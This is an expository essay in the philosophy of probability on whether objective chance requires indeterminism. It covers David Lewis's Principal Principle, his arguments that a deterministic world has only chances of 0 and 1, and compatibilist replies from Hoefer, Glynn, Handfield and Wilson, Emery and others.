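# Determinism and objective chance: Lewis's view that chance requires indeterminism, and its rivals

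## What do determinism, chance and credence mean?

Suppose someone tosses a coin in a world where Newton's laws of motion hold. The coin's upward speed determines how long it stays in the air, and its rate of spin determines how often it turns over. Together they determine which face ends up on top, so only one result is possible once the coin has left the hand. Yet almost anyone would give heads a probability of about one half, on this toss and on later ones.

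Philosophers disagree about what that number describes. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) held that in such a world the coin's chance of landing heads is either 1 or 0, because the laws and the past already fix the result. People can still use one half as their degree of confidence in heads, but on his view it is not the chance of heads. Lewis's opponents hold that heads still has an objective probability of about one half. The disagreement also matters for science, since physicists assign probabilities to the behaviour of gases, and biologists to the inheritance of genes, without first finding out whether the fundamental laws of nature are deterministic.

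### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. This means that a full description of the later world follows, by logic and mathematics, from the laws and a full description of the earlier one. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, sets out the philosopher John Earman's more exact version, which uses possible worlds (complete ways things could be). A world is deterministic if every world that has the same laws and matches it at one moment also matches it at all other moments. Christian List and Marcus Pivato express the same idea by saying that the history of a deterministic world up to any moment has only one possible continuation.

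The state that fixes later events has to be the state of the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who looks up and notices the light of Sirius. A month earlier that light was still far outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time did not fix what she would see. Likewise, speed and spin fix the result of a toss only if no gust of wind or hand interferes, whereas the state of the whole world includes the wind and the hand.

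Determinism is the claim that the present fixes the future. It is easy to confuse with predictability, which concerns whether anyone could work the future out. The most famous statement of determinism combines the two ideas. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can carry out any calculation. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. But a deterministic system can be hard to predict. On an idealised billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, two shots that begin almost alike take very different paths after a few bounces off the obstacle. Newton's laws fix each path exactly, but a player who measures the first shot with the slightest error cannot predict where the ball will be a little later. Some parts of a world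 might also be highly predictable even though its laws left other things open.

Determinism also differs from causation. The start of a football match on television may cause a man to go to the fridge for a beer, but only if his phone does not ring with bad news and nothing else stops him, and nobody can list every possible exception. Determinism needs no such list, because it concerns the whole state of the world. It also has no built-in direction. In the physical theories that philosophers usually discuss, if the present state fixes the future then it fixes the past as well, whereas hardly anyone thinks that today's events cause yesterday's.

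Whether the actual world is deterministic is an open question. Even Newton's mechanics allows exceptions to determinism. Gravity among as few as five bodies can drive an object off to infinity in a finite time, and the same solution run backwards has an object arriving from infinity, which nothing in the earlier state determines. The dispute about chance doesn't depend on whether our world is deterministic, because it is about whether a coin could still have a one-half chance of landing heads if the world were deterministic.

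### Four readings of "the probability of heads is one half"

The mathematics of probability rests on a few axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is below 0. Whatever is bound to happen has probability 1. And if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if a coin must land heads or tails, and heads has probability one half, tails does too.

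The axioms do not determine what probabilities measure. Shares of a length or a volume satisfy them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. So does a function that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. That function is useless as a general account of probability, which is meant to allow values in between, but Lewis thought it gave the chances in a deterministic world.

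The numbers may measure credence, a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who uses the sentence this way is saying that they are exactly as confident of heads as of tails. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed defining credence through betting. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. On his definition, a person has a credence of one half in heads if 50 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. Two people can have different credences about the same toss without disagreeing about any physical fact.

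Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. On this reading the sentence means that the evidence about the coin supports heads and tails equally, whatever anyone believes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson distinguishes evidential probability from both credence and chance. Evidence can count strongly against a hypothesis that everyone is irrationally certain of, and a proposed law of nature can be improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1.

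A relative frequency is the share of cases in a series that have some feature. If probabilities are relative frequencies, a probability of one half for heads means that half of the tosses in the series land heads. This is compatible with determinism, because a sequence of results that the laws fix in every detail can still be half heads. If chances were simply frequencies, Lewis would be wrong that chance requires indeterminism, and the dispute would be largely settled. But frequencies serve badly as the probabilities of single events. A coin that is tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it is, and no coin can land heads in exactly half of an odd number of tosses. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who identified probability with frequency in an idealised infinite series, accepted the consequence and said that the "probability of death" of one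 particular person has no meaning.

Chance is the objective probability of a particular outcome, whatever anyone believes about it. Here the sentence means that this particular toss has a probability of one half of landing heads. Bradley compares chance with length, which also comes in degrees and belongs to things in the world. But no instrument measures chance directly, and philosophers identify it mainly by what it is supposed to do. Observed frequencies are evidence of chances, and chances explain the frequencies. Scientific theories, such as Mendel's account of inheritance, contain chances. A person who knows the chance of an outcome should ordinarily have a credence equal to it, which is roughly the rule Lewis named the Principal Principle.

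How strictly we take the word "objective" affects the whole dispute. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, takes it very strictly, requiring that a chance not depend on people's evidence, the kind of creatures they are or how they reason. By this standard, even the credence that a perfectly rational person ought to have is not a chance, because it varies with what that person has been in a position to learn. A defender of chance in a deterministic world must therefore show more than that one half is a sensible number to use for the coin, since Lewis could accept that too.

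### The two camps

A nontrivial chance is a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Incompatibilism is the view that a deterministic world contains no nontrivial chances, so a coin that lands heads in such a world had a chance of 1 of landing heads. Compatibilism is the view that a deterministic world can contain nontrivial chances. Gallow observes in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance* that a single chance of two thirds anywhere in a deterministic world would be enough for compatibilism to be true, so a compatibilist need not accept that the coin's chance of landing heads is one half.

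The best-known incompatibilists are Karl Popper, Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer. Compatibilists include Barry Loewer, Carl Hoefer, Jenann Ismael, Luke Glynn, Elliott Sober, and List and Pivato. Their theories differ a good deal, and some would reject each other's reasons. According to Emery, compatibilism has been becoming more popular among philosophers, but incompatibilism remains more intuitive, because if it is already settled that one horse will win the Kentucky Derby, it sounds wrong to add that another horse has an even chance of winning.

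The same two labels are common in the debate about free will, where a compatibilist thinks that people can act freely in a deterministic world. Here they concern chance. Lewis defended compatibilism about free will but rejected it about chance.

The disagreement may be partly about the word "chance". Compatibilists and incompatibilists both accept that a driver is less likely to have an accident at a roundabout than at an intersection. An incompatibilist who believes in determinism may call these probabilities epistemic, meaning that they reflect limited knowledge, and refuse to call them chances. Gallow argues that if this incompatibilist accepts everything else compatibilists believe about such probabilities, the two disagree only about how to use the word. The substantive question is whether these probabilities come from people's ignorance or from the way the world is.

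### From Laplace to Popper

In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, Laplace wrote that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two seem different. He held that probability is "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". For example, we may know that exactly one of three events will happen but have no reason to expect one of them more than another. He derived a rule from this for finding probabilities, which is to split the situation into cases about which we are equally undecided, then divide the number of favourable cases by the number of all cases. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is three sixths.

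The rule is difficult to apply to a biased coin. If long experience shows that a coin lands heads six times in ten, there are still only two faces to count, and it is hard to see what the ten equally possible cases would be. Laplace had another rule for learning from experience, under which an event that has happened N times in a row has a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) of happening the next time. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is therefore 11/12. This number is based on past results rather than the symmetry of the coin.

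Nineteenth-century writers gave such records more and more weight. Laplace had already remarked, later in the same work, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, that as observations multiply, the effects of many disturbing causes cancel out and the averages reveal the underlying phenomenon. In 1876 the English logician John Venn wrote of the proportion of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Over the same decades James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann brought probability into the theory of gases, whose molecules they assumed moved by Newton's laws. Physicists were now using probabilities to explain how matter behaves in a world they supposed to be deterministic.

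Popper, a philosopher of science, wanted probabilities that were as objective as Venn's proportions but that also applied to single events. Quantum mechanics seemed to require them, since physicists give a single radium atom a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain kind of result. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had anticipated the idea in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", something like a habit in a person. Peirce placed this property in the die, whereas Popper placed it in the whole arrangement for throwing. Popper's choice seems better, because a coin biased towards heads would probably show less bias on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, although the coin itself would be the same.

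Popper first understood a propensity as the tendency of a repeatable experiment to yield a certain frequency in the long run, and later as a feature of the particular physical situation. Both versions lead naturally to incompatibilism. If the conditions of an experiment include everything that affects its result, then in a deterministic world every exact repetition has the same result, so the propensity is 1 or 0. Critics object that "propensity" names whatever makes a coin land heads half the time without explaining what it is.

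### The loaded die and the perfect predictor

Laplace's view has difficulty explaining why a roulette wheel stops on black at a steady rate over many thousands of spins, which allows a casino to plan its income. Ignorance does not produce that rate, and the wheel would go on producing it if nobody were watching. The law of large numbers does not explain the rate either. According to this theorem, which the encyclopedia article *Probability and Chance* illustrates with coin tosses, the share of successes in many independent trials with the same probability of success will very probably be close to that probability. If the probability that goes into the theorem is only a credence, the result is only another credence, this time about the share. A gambler can use that credence to decide how confident to be, but it does not explain why the wheel behaves as it does.

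Gallow adds the case of a loaded die. The die is unfair because of where the weight lies inside it, so a casino that used it could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the load. Yet a gambler who doesn't know about the load is equally undecided about the six faces, so Laplace's rule would give each face a probability of one sixth.

An opposing view is that someone who knew enough about a coin toss would have no use for a probability of one half. Laplace's demon would know how every toss ends, and people have made limited progress toward such knowledge. Höltgen (2026) recounts in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos in the 1960s that improved their predictions of roulette. In 2007, the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues described a machine that controls a toss so precisely that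 a coin that starts heads up lands heads up.

It is hard to believe that the machine's coin has an even chance of landing tails. But a coin tossed by hand may leave the hand with exactly the speed and spin that the machine would have given it. The two tosses are then alike in every physical respect that bears on the result, and the most obvious difference between them is what the onlookers know. Gallow, a compatibilist, counts this among the central intuitions behind incompatibilism. A compatibilist can reply that the set-ups still differ, because the machine gives the coin nearly the same speed and spin every time and a hand does not. This reply works only if the chance of a single toss can depend on the kind of set-up it comes from, and not just on the exact state in which it begins.

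## Why did Lewis hold that a deterministic world has no chances?

Lewis thought the chance of each outcome of a coin toss depends on the exact state in which the toss begins, not on whether a hand or a machine tossed the coin. His reasons come from his theory of how beliefs about chance should guide other beliefs, which he set out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980).

### The Principal Principle

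Lewis called himself a subjectivist because he took probability to be a measure of reasonable belief. But he thought science also needs objective chance. For instance, the belief that any atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a certain chance of decaying within a year is a belief about atoms, and it could be false. He meant the chance of a single event, which he distinguished from frequency. If a coin has the same chance of heads on each of many tosses, and that chance is neither 0 nor 1, every possible proportion of heads has some chance of turning up, so the proportion and the chance can differ.

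Lewis began with questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon. If a person is sure that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and knows nothing else that bears on the result, their credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose they also know that the coin's centre of mass is off centre, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it landed heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. If they are still sure that the chance at noon is 50%, their credence should stay at 50%, though it may be unreasonable to stay so sure. This is because the new evidence bears on the result only by bearing on the chance, and they are already sure what the chance is.

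Another kind of evidence does affect what the person's credence in heads should be. Suppose a fairly reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the coin landed heads. The person is still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but their credence in heads should now be close to 100%.

People are often unsure what the chance is. Lewis imagined someone, with no news of the result, who has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be the average of the three possible chances, weighted by how strongly they believe in each:

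(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62

So they should be 62% confident of heads, although they are certain that the chance of heads is not 62%.

The rule behind all these answers is the Principal Principle:

C(A/XE) = x

- A is the proposition whose chance is in question, such as that the coin lands heads.
- x is any number from 0 to 1.
- X is the proposition that the chance of A, at a certain time t, equals x.
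- E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at t.
- C is a reasonable initial credence function, which means the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could start with before learning anything.
- The slash means "given". C(A/XE) is the credence in A on the supposition that X and E are true. It equals the credence in A, X and E together, divided by the credence in X and E together.

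Under Lewis's Principal Principle, a reasonable person who is certain of the chance of an outcome, and whose other evidence is all admissible, has a credence in the outcome equal to its chance. The principle does not require anyone to match their credence to a chance they don't know. If a coin is fair but a person has good evidence that it is biased towards heads, a credence of 80% in heads may be reasonable. Lewis thought the principle captured everything we know about chance, and he asked philosophers to reject any analysis of chance that conflicted with it.

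### Which evidence is admissible?

Lewis described admissible evidence as evidence that affects credence about an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. He compared it to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case once a jury knows that the suspect fired the gun. The principle would have no use if no evidence were admissible, but it would lead to contradictions if all evidence were, because someone who had just learned that the coin landed heads would still have to be 50% confident that it did. Lewis had no definition that covered every case, so he named two kinds of evidence that he thought were generally admissible.

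One kind is history, meaning facts about particular events up to the time in question. Just before a toss, this includes the results of all earlier tosses and every detail of the coin, the tosser and anything nearby that might interfere, "no matter how hard it might be to discover". Facts about the past ordinarily bear on future results only by bearing on their chances, as the 86 heads did. Lewis allowed for strange exceptions. If a seer had foreseen the toss, or a time traveller had watched it and come back, the past would already contain information about the result. He set these cases aside and treated all history as admissible.

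The other kind is information about how chance depends on history. Lewis explained it with a labyrinth. Someone enters at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork to choose their turn. They may start with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 they have strayed far from the centre and their chance has fallen to 26%, but after some lucky turns it is 78% at 11:45. They reach the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. Each new chance is the earlier one updated to take account of everything that has happened in between.

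At 11:00, the information that the person's chance at 11:30 will be 26% is inadmissible, because it reveals their bad luck in the first half hour. The information that their chance would be 26% if they reached a certain spot at 11:30 is admissible, because it leaves open whether they will get there. But Lewis held that a conditional is inadmissible if, combined with admissible facts about the past, it would reveal such information about future chances.

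Lewis combined the two kinds of evidence. Let H be the complete history of a world up to time t. Let T be its complete theory of chance, which consists of every true statement of the form "if history up to a certain time went exactly like this, the chances would then be such and such". Both are admissible, so H and T together can serve as the evidence E. Since they also imply what the chance of A is, there is no need to mention X separately, and the principle becomes:

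P(A) = C(A/HT)

The chance of A at time t, P(A), equals the credence that a reasonable person would have in A given the full history of the world up to t and the full theory of chance. Lewis admitted that this version of the Principal Principle has less direct intuitive support than the original, but he found it easier to use. It implies that chances obey the ordinary axioms of probability, because reasonable credences do. It also implies that the past is no longer chancy. If a coin has already landed heads, the history includes that fact, so the chance of heads is now 1.

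Lewis pictured all possible worlds spread out over a surface and divided into tiny squares, so that the worlds in any one square have the same history up to t and the same theory of chance. A world is black if the coin lands heads in it and white if it does not. From a distance each square looks grey, and the darker the grey, the higher the chance of heads. If we also require the worlds in a square to have the same laws, then all the worlds in a deterministic square have the same future, because they share both their past and their laws. The square is therefore completely black or completely white.

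### From determinism to chances of 0 and 1

The same conclusion follows from the original principle. Jonathan Schaffer used a short derivation in *Deterministic Chance?* as one of several arguments for incompatibilism, and Glynn (2010) restated it in *Deterministic Chance* to reject it. Suppose that a coin lands heads in a deterministic world. Let A be the proposition that it lands heads, t a moment just before the toss, H the world's complete history up to t, and L its laws of nature.

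1. Suppose that the chance of A at t is x. Call this claim X.
2. Since the world is deterministic, H and L together entail A.
3. H is admissible at t.
4. L is admissible at t.
5. If H and L are each admissible, then H and L together are admissible.
6. X, H and L are all true in this world, so they are compatible.
7. By the Principal Principle, C(A/XHL) = x.
8. But H and L entail A, and credence in a proposition given something that entails it is 1. So C(A/XHL) = 1.
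9. Therefore x = 1.

If the coin lands tails instead, H and L entail that A is false, and the same reasoning gives x = 0. The argument applies to any outcome in a deterministic world, so every such outcome has a chance of 1 or 0.

Several of these steps are hard to dispute. The entailment in step 2 is what determinism means, and step 8 follows from the mathematics of probability. A complete history is so specific that one might expect a credence of zero in it, and dividing by that credence would then be impossible. Lewis avoided this by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The Principal Principle has wide support on both sides. Bradley remarks that philosophers dispute the exact form of the link between known chances and credences, but not its existence.

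The case for treating the laws as admissible is much weaker. In 1980 Lewis listed history and the theory of chance (T) as admissible, but not the laws of nature as such, though he counted lawful generalisations about chance as part of T. Glynn and others state his reformulated principle with the laws L in place of T. This substitution matters because the contradiction arises only when we add the deterministic laws. If T contained only the statement that after history H the chance of heads is 50%, H and T would not entail heads, and a reasonable person could have a credence of 50% in heads given both.

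An incompatibilist can reply that the laws belong in the theory of chance, because a law under which heads must follow H implies that heads then has a chance of 1. A compatibilist denies this, holding that the law implies that the coin will land heads but leaves open what chance it had of doing so.

Opponents of the argument disagree about which step to reject. Carl Hoefer, whose objection Glynn quotes and accepts, rejects the claim that H and L together are admissible. Handfield and Wilson (2013), in *Chance and Context*, instead reject the assumption that history is admissible in unlimited detail. They argue that the original Principal Principle is neutral about determinism, and that Lewis introduced incompatibilism by making this assumption when he reformulated the principle. If H described the coin and the tosser only roughly, H and L would not entail that the coin lands heads.

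The derivation also assumes that A has only one chance at a time. Handfield and Wilson call this the Chance Exclusion Principle, and they reject it. If a toss could have one chance relative to its exact state and another relative to a rougher description, the derivation would show only that the chance relative to the exact state is 1 or 0.

### Levi and counterfeit chance

Lewis's best-known rejections of chance in a deterministic world date from 1986, though later authors sometimes cite the 1980 paper for this view. That year he reprinted the paper in the second volume of his *Philosophical Papers* with several postscripts. One of them, "Chance without chance?", replies to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wanted to know how chance could fit with determinism. Lewis's answer, which Glynn quotes, was "it can't be done". He argued that if the chance of heads is 0 or 1, it cannot also be 50%.

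In the 1986 postscripts to *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis wrote that "there is no chance without chance", meaning that if our world is deterministic, it has no chances except 0 and 1. He held the same about deterministic enclaves, which are deterministic parts of an otherwise chancy world. If a roulette wheel were such an enclave, black would have a chance of either 0 or 1 on every spin, even if atoms elsewhere decayed by chance.

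Lewis considered whether Levi might be an instrumentalist about determinism, someone who calls coins deterministic because it is useful to treat them that way, without believing that they are. A coin could then be chancy in truth and deterministic in a useful fiction with little conflict, just as nobody really lived at 221B Baker Street although Sherlock Holmes lived there in fiction. Lewis himself thought that real coins most likely were chancy, partly because air resistance depends on chance events in the chemical bonds between the coin and the air. But instrumentalism doesn't help someone who believes that coins are literally deterministic and also literally have a 50% chance of landing heads.

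Lewis thought that the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms had already explained what a determinist means by calling a coin fair, in their accounts of what he called "counterfeit chance". In his own explanation, he noted that the squares in his picture of chance divide up the possibilities in a natural way. Before the event, people can to some extent investigate which square they are in, but they cannot feasibly investigate anything that would divide a square further, because that would require news from the future. So if reasonable people investigate enough, their credences should approach the chances, and further feasible investigation will not move them away again.

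A broader group of possibilities can also support a credence that further evidence won't change, if we count only evidence we could realistically gather. For example, we might group together all the possibilities in which someone tosses an ordinary coin by hand, whatever its exact speed and spin. A reasonable person who knows that the actual toss belongs to this group will be about 50% confident of heads. Examining the coin or watching more tosses won't change that, as long as nobody can measure a toss precisely while it is happening. This 50% is a counterfeit chance, which is the reasonable credence given the true description at a certain level of detail.

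Lewis thought counterfeit chance second-rate because its value depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For a gambler without the device that Thorp and Shannon carried into casinos, all the spins of a roulette wheel that look alike may belong in one group. A finer grouping is feasible for a gambler with the device, and the counterfeit chance of black on a particular spin may then be quite different. Unless something settles which standard of feasibility to use, there may be no definite answer to what the counterfeit chance is. Lewis did not want such quantities in fundamental physics, or even in a theory of radioactive decay, but he thought they were good enough for "the conversational needs of determinist gamblers".

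Physicists, like gamblers, need counterfeit chances. They use probabilities to explain why ice melts in warm water, within a theory whose basic laws are deterministic. In *Determinism and Chance*, Barry Loewer (2001) asks what anyone's ignorance of the exact state of the water could have to do with the melting. Lewis's remark about gamblers doesn't answer this. Counterfeit chances seem unable to explain the melting if they are only reasonable credences, and if they can explain it, they are more important than Lewis's name for them suggests.

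Loewer also complains that neither Lewis nor Popper gives much of an argument for incompatibilism, and he supplies one for them. In a deterministic world, the initial conditions and the laws entail every other fact, so there seems to be nothing left for a statement of probability to describe. Laplace's demon would know everything without using probabilities, and they could only be a measure of our ignorance. But the initial conditions and the laws also entail how often coins land heads, which is a fact the demon could know and which doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The argument leaves open whether facts about chance are like this.

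### Laws that never had a chance of being false

The 1986 postscripts contain another argument that leads to incompatibilism, one that does not use the laws as evidence. Lewis held that the laws are the general principles of the best system, the set of truths that best balances simplicity and informativeness. In the postscripts he added that a statement can belong to such a system only if it never had any chance of being false. Otherwise a regularity that came about by luck might count as a law.

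He then argued that the chances can never conflict with the laws. Suppose that a complete history H and the laws together rule out tails, but that tails would still have some chance if H came about. At an earlier time, when H itself had some chance, there was some chance that H would come about and that tails would then have a chance. Lewis held that if there is some chance that an event will later have a chance, the event already has some chance, so there was already some chance of H followed by tails. The laws had no chance of being false, so there was some chance that H, tails and the laws would all be true together. But H and the laws rule out tails, and a contradiction can't have any chance of being true. In a deterministic world, history and the laws rule out everything that doesn't happen, so whatever doesn't happen had no chance of happening.

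A compatibilist can accept that deterministic laws never have a chance of being false and still resist this argument. The step from a later chance of tails to an earlier chance of H followed by tails assumes that the later chance depends on everything in H. If the chance of tails depends only on a rough description of the toss, it can be 50% even when the exact history rules tails out. This supports Handfield and Wilson's diagnosis, because both arguments assume that chance depends on history in unlimited detail, although only one treats the laws as evidence.

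In *Humean Supervenience Debugged* (1994), Lewis wanted the best system to determine the chances as well as the laws. A system could include statements about chances, and would be judged partly by how probable it made the actual course of events. He kept a restriction that favours incompatibilism. As Glynn reports it, no system may state that an outcome will happen without also stating that the outcome never had a chance of not happening. If the laws imply that heads will follow history H, the system must give zero chance to H occurring without heads. Once H is past, it has a chance of 1, so heads must have a chance of 1 too.

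Lewis did change the Principal Principle. On his new theory, the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, so someone who knows the present chances also knows a little about the future. This creates a problem he had already described in the postscripts. A possible future may have some chance of happening even though, if it happened, the present chances would be different from what they are. Someone who is certain of the present chances should have zero credence in that future, because it contradicts what they know. But by the Principal Principle, their credence should equal its chance, which is more than zero.

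In 1986 Lewis saw that he could avoid the problem by calling information about chances inadmissible, but he thought this would cripple the principle. In 1994 he accepted a correction that Michael Thau and Ned Hall had helped him find. Under the corrected principle, the credence in A given H and T should equal the chance of A given T, rather than the chance of A. The correction does not make room for nontrivial chances in a deterministic world. If H and T together entail heads, the credence in heads is 1, so the chance of heads given T must also be 1. But Lewis now accepted that evidence can be slightly inadmissible, and that even information about chances usually is.

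### Does the argument depend on what counts as admissible?

Lewis describes evidence about an outcome as admissible only if it affects credence in that outcome entirely by way of its chance. Hoefer argues, in the passage Glynn quotes, that the complete history and the deterministic laws fail this test. Together they contain all the information there could be about whether the coin lands heads, and that information does not come by way of the chance of heads. A compatibilist can compare them to the witness who reports the result in the afternoon. The report should raise a person's credence almost to 100%, but nobody concludes that the chance just before noon was almost 100%.

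Lewis's rule about conditionals in the labyrinth helps the compatibilist here. He excluded any conditional that would reveal future chances when combined with admissible facts about the past. If heads has a 50% chance before the toss, then a law under which heads must follow H does this, since together with H it reveals that the chance of heads will soon be 1. So the law should be inadmissible. An incompatibilist will answer that in a deterministic world the chance of heads was 1 all along, and that history and the laws reveal the result by revealing that chance. Both replies are consistent, but each assumes an answer to the question in dispute. We cannot use the test of admissibility to decide between them, because we need to know what the chances are to apply it.

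The obvious complaint about the compatibilist's proposal is that it is ad hoc, a restriction made only to save nontrivial chances. Bradley reports that Aidan Lyon takes propositions about history and the laws to be clearly admissible, and concludes that probabilities between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world cannot guide credence as chances should. Lewis's second question about the coin makes the complaint harder to dismiss. Nearly everyone will agree that the position of the coin's centre of mass is admissible, but its speed and spin are also physical facts about it, and are equally part of the past once the coin is in the air. The complaint is fair if the only reason to exclude them is that including them would make the chance 1 or 0.

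Handfield and Wilson offer an independent reason. They propose that admissible evidence is available evidence, meaning what people could know in the context in which they are talking about chance. In an ordinary conversation about a coin toss, people could know the coin's shape but not its exact speed and spin. The proposal sensibly separates admissible from inadmissible evidence and explains the separation, but it also makes admissibility depend on context. In a laboratory with good enough instruments, the speed and spin are available, and the same toss may then have a chance of heads close to 1 or 0. Handfield and Wilson accept this, and compare it to how what someone "could" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Glynn instead counts laws as admissible only if they are of the same kind as those that give the chance, so for a chance that comes from genetics, only the laws of genetics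 are admissible.

Compatibilists still have to say what someone who knows both the rough chance and the exact state should believe. Handfield and Wilson hold that the chance based on more detail takes priority for anyone who knows it. Glynn also finds it plausible that a person who knew the complete history and all the laws of a deterministic world should be certain of the result. So the 50% chance of heads is a guide for people who lack some of that information. But in an indeterministic world, no information about the past could be a better guide to whether a tritium atom will decay than its chance of decaying. Lewis wanted to reserve the word "chance" for probabilities of that kind.

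The chances that Handfield and Wilson defend are very close to what Lewis called counterfeit chances. Both are the credences that would be reasonable for someone who knew only a true but incomplete description of the situation. Lewis denied that these were genuine chances because they vary with the description, but Handfield and Wilson conclude that they are the chances people normally talk about. They point out that if Lewis were right, a gambler could not properly say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads without good reason to believe that determinism is false. Lewis could reply that the gambler is saying something true about counterfeit chance. On everyday speech, then, the two sides disagree mainly about which probabilities should be called chances.

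The derivation therefore shows only that if chances must reflect every detail of the past and the laws, a deterministic world has no nontrivial chances. It doesn't show why chances must reflect all of this. Loewer suggests that part of Lewis's reason was that he thought chances always come from laws about how one state of the world leads to the next. On that picture, there are no nontrivial chances when the laws allow only one next state. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, argues that Lewis's followers can give up his incompatibilism and keep his core views. Defending his incompatibilism requires a reason to think that chances must reflect the whole past and the laws, and Schaffer looks for one in the connections between chance and possibility, time, laws and causation.

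## What else in the idea of chance seems to exclude determinism?

Many functions satisfy the axioms of probability, and most of them have nothing to do with chance. In *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), Schaffer proposed to identify the chance function by the role that chance plays. He described this role by six links, connecting chance to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness (what a thing is like apart from its surroundings), lawhood and causation. He concluded that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can play this role.

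Glynn considers this the most developed argument for incompatibilism, though he rejects its conclusion. But Schaffer assumed that a chance depends only on the outcome, the world and the time. He treated it as a separate question whether determinism is compatible with a "chance" that also depends on something else, such as how roughly we describe the situation. He also thought that giving a determined outcome a chance of one half would break only the links to credence, possibility and lawhood. The link to credence breaks as it does in Lewis's derivation, because someone who took account of the whole past and the laws would have to be certain of heads.

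### Possibility

If a coin has some chance of landing tails, then landing tails must be possible. Nearly everyone accepts this, though the converse is false. If someone throws a dart with an infinitely fine tip at random, each point on the board has a chance of 0 of being hit, yet the dart can hit any of them.

John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter made the connection more exact in *The Big Bad Bug* (1993), a paper about theories of chance like Lewis's. Under their Basic Chance Principle, an outcome with some chance of happening does happen in at least one possible world that has the same history up to that time and gives the outcome the same chance. Schaffer's version, the Realization Principle, also mentions the laws. If the chance of A at time t in a world w is greater than 0, then there is a possible world that

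- has the same laws as w,
- has the same history as w up to t, and
- is a world in which A happens.

Suppose a coin in a deterministic world is about to land heads, and someone gives tails a chance of one half. By the Realization Principle, the coin lands tails in some world with the same laws and the same past. But determinism rules out such a world. So the chance of tails is 0, and the chance of heads is 1.

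The 1993 principle doesn't lead to this result so directly. A compatibilist can satisfy it with a world where the past is the same and tails still has a chance of one half, but slightly different laws of motion make the coin land tails. Schaffer argued that anyone who accepts the older principle should accept the newer one too. Still, the case against determinism depends largely on requiring the same laws, and that requirement goes well beyond the ordinary thought that what has a chance of happening must be possible.

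Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, questions the requirement of the same history. What is possible depends on which facts we hold fixed. Sally cannot get to a party that ends in one second if we hold fixed that she is still in her office across town, but she could have been there if we don't. Emery applies this to an ice cube in a glass of lukewarm water. Newton's laws allow a few exact arrangements of the molecules from which the ice would grow while the water around it began to boil. If we hold fixed only the temperature, volume and other large-scale facts, the ice could either melt or grow, but if we hold fixed the position and momentum of every molecule, only one of these is possible. A compatibilist can therefore accept that chance requires possibility, but hold fixed only the large-scale history.

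One argument for holding the exact history fixed is that the large-scale history leaves something out. Emery replies that the exact history also leaves out the future. It would be complete only if the future did not exist, and that view of time fits badly with the theory of relativity. Under relativity, there is no single correct answer to which distant events are happening now, so if the future did not exist, what exists would differ from one observer to another. But if the future exists and the aim is to leave nothing out, we should hold the future fixed as well. Then no outcome would have a chance other than 0 or 1, even in an indeterministic world, because the complete history already includes the result of every experiment. Emery concludes that the incompatibilist's principle either depends on a contested view of time or rules out nontrivial chances altogether.

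Some recent work seriously considers eliminating chance. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2021) uses a broader conception of determinism, on which the laws may fix a world's history as a whole even if the past does not fix the future. For example, a law might require that exactly half of all the coin tosses in history land heads. Given the past, most single tosses could still go either way, but the law contains no probabilities. Someone who knew the law and nothing else about the next toss should be about 50% confident of heads. The paper derives chances from constraints on frequencies in this way, and concludes that they behave like credences because they are credences about a large stretch of history. It allows that we could describe this as either reducing chance to such constraints or eliminating it. If the approach is right, an outcome the past leaves open need not involve objective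 chance, so indeterminism in Lewis's sense would not guarantee chance either.

An incompatibilist can accept that the future exists and single out the exact past for another reason, perhaps that it contains everything that could cause the result. Emery answers that a chance should then depend on the actual causes, which may not include every microscopic detail. A cue ball would still have knocked the eight ball into the pocket if one of its particles had been moving slightly differently. This reply suits billiard balls better than coins, because a small difference in a coin's speed can change which face ends up on top, which makes the exact speed a good candidate for a cause of the coin's landing heads.

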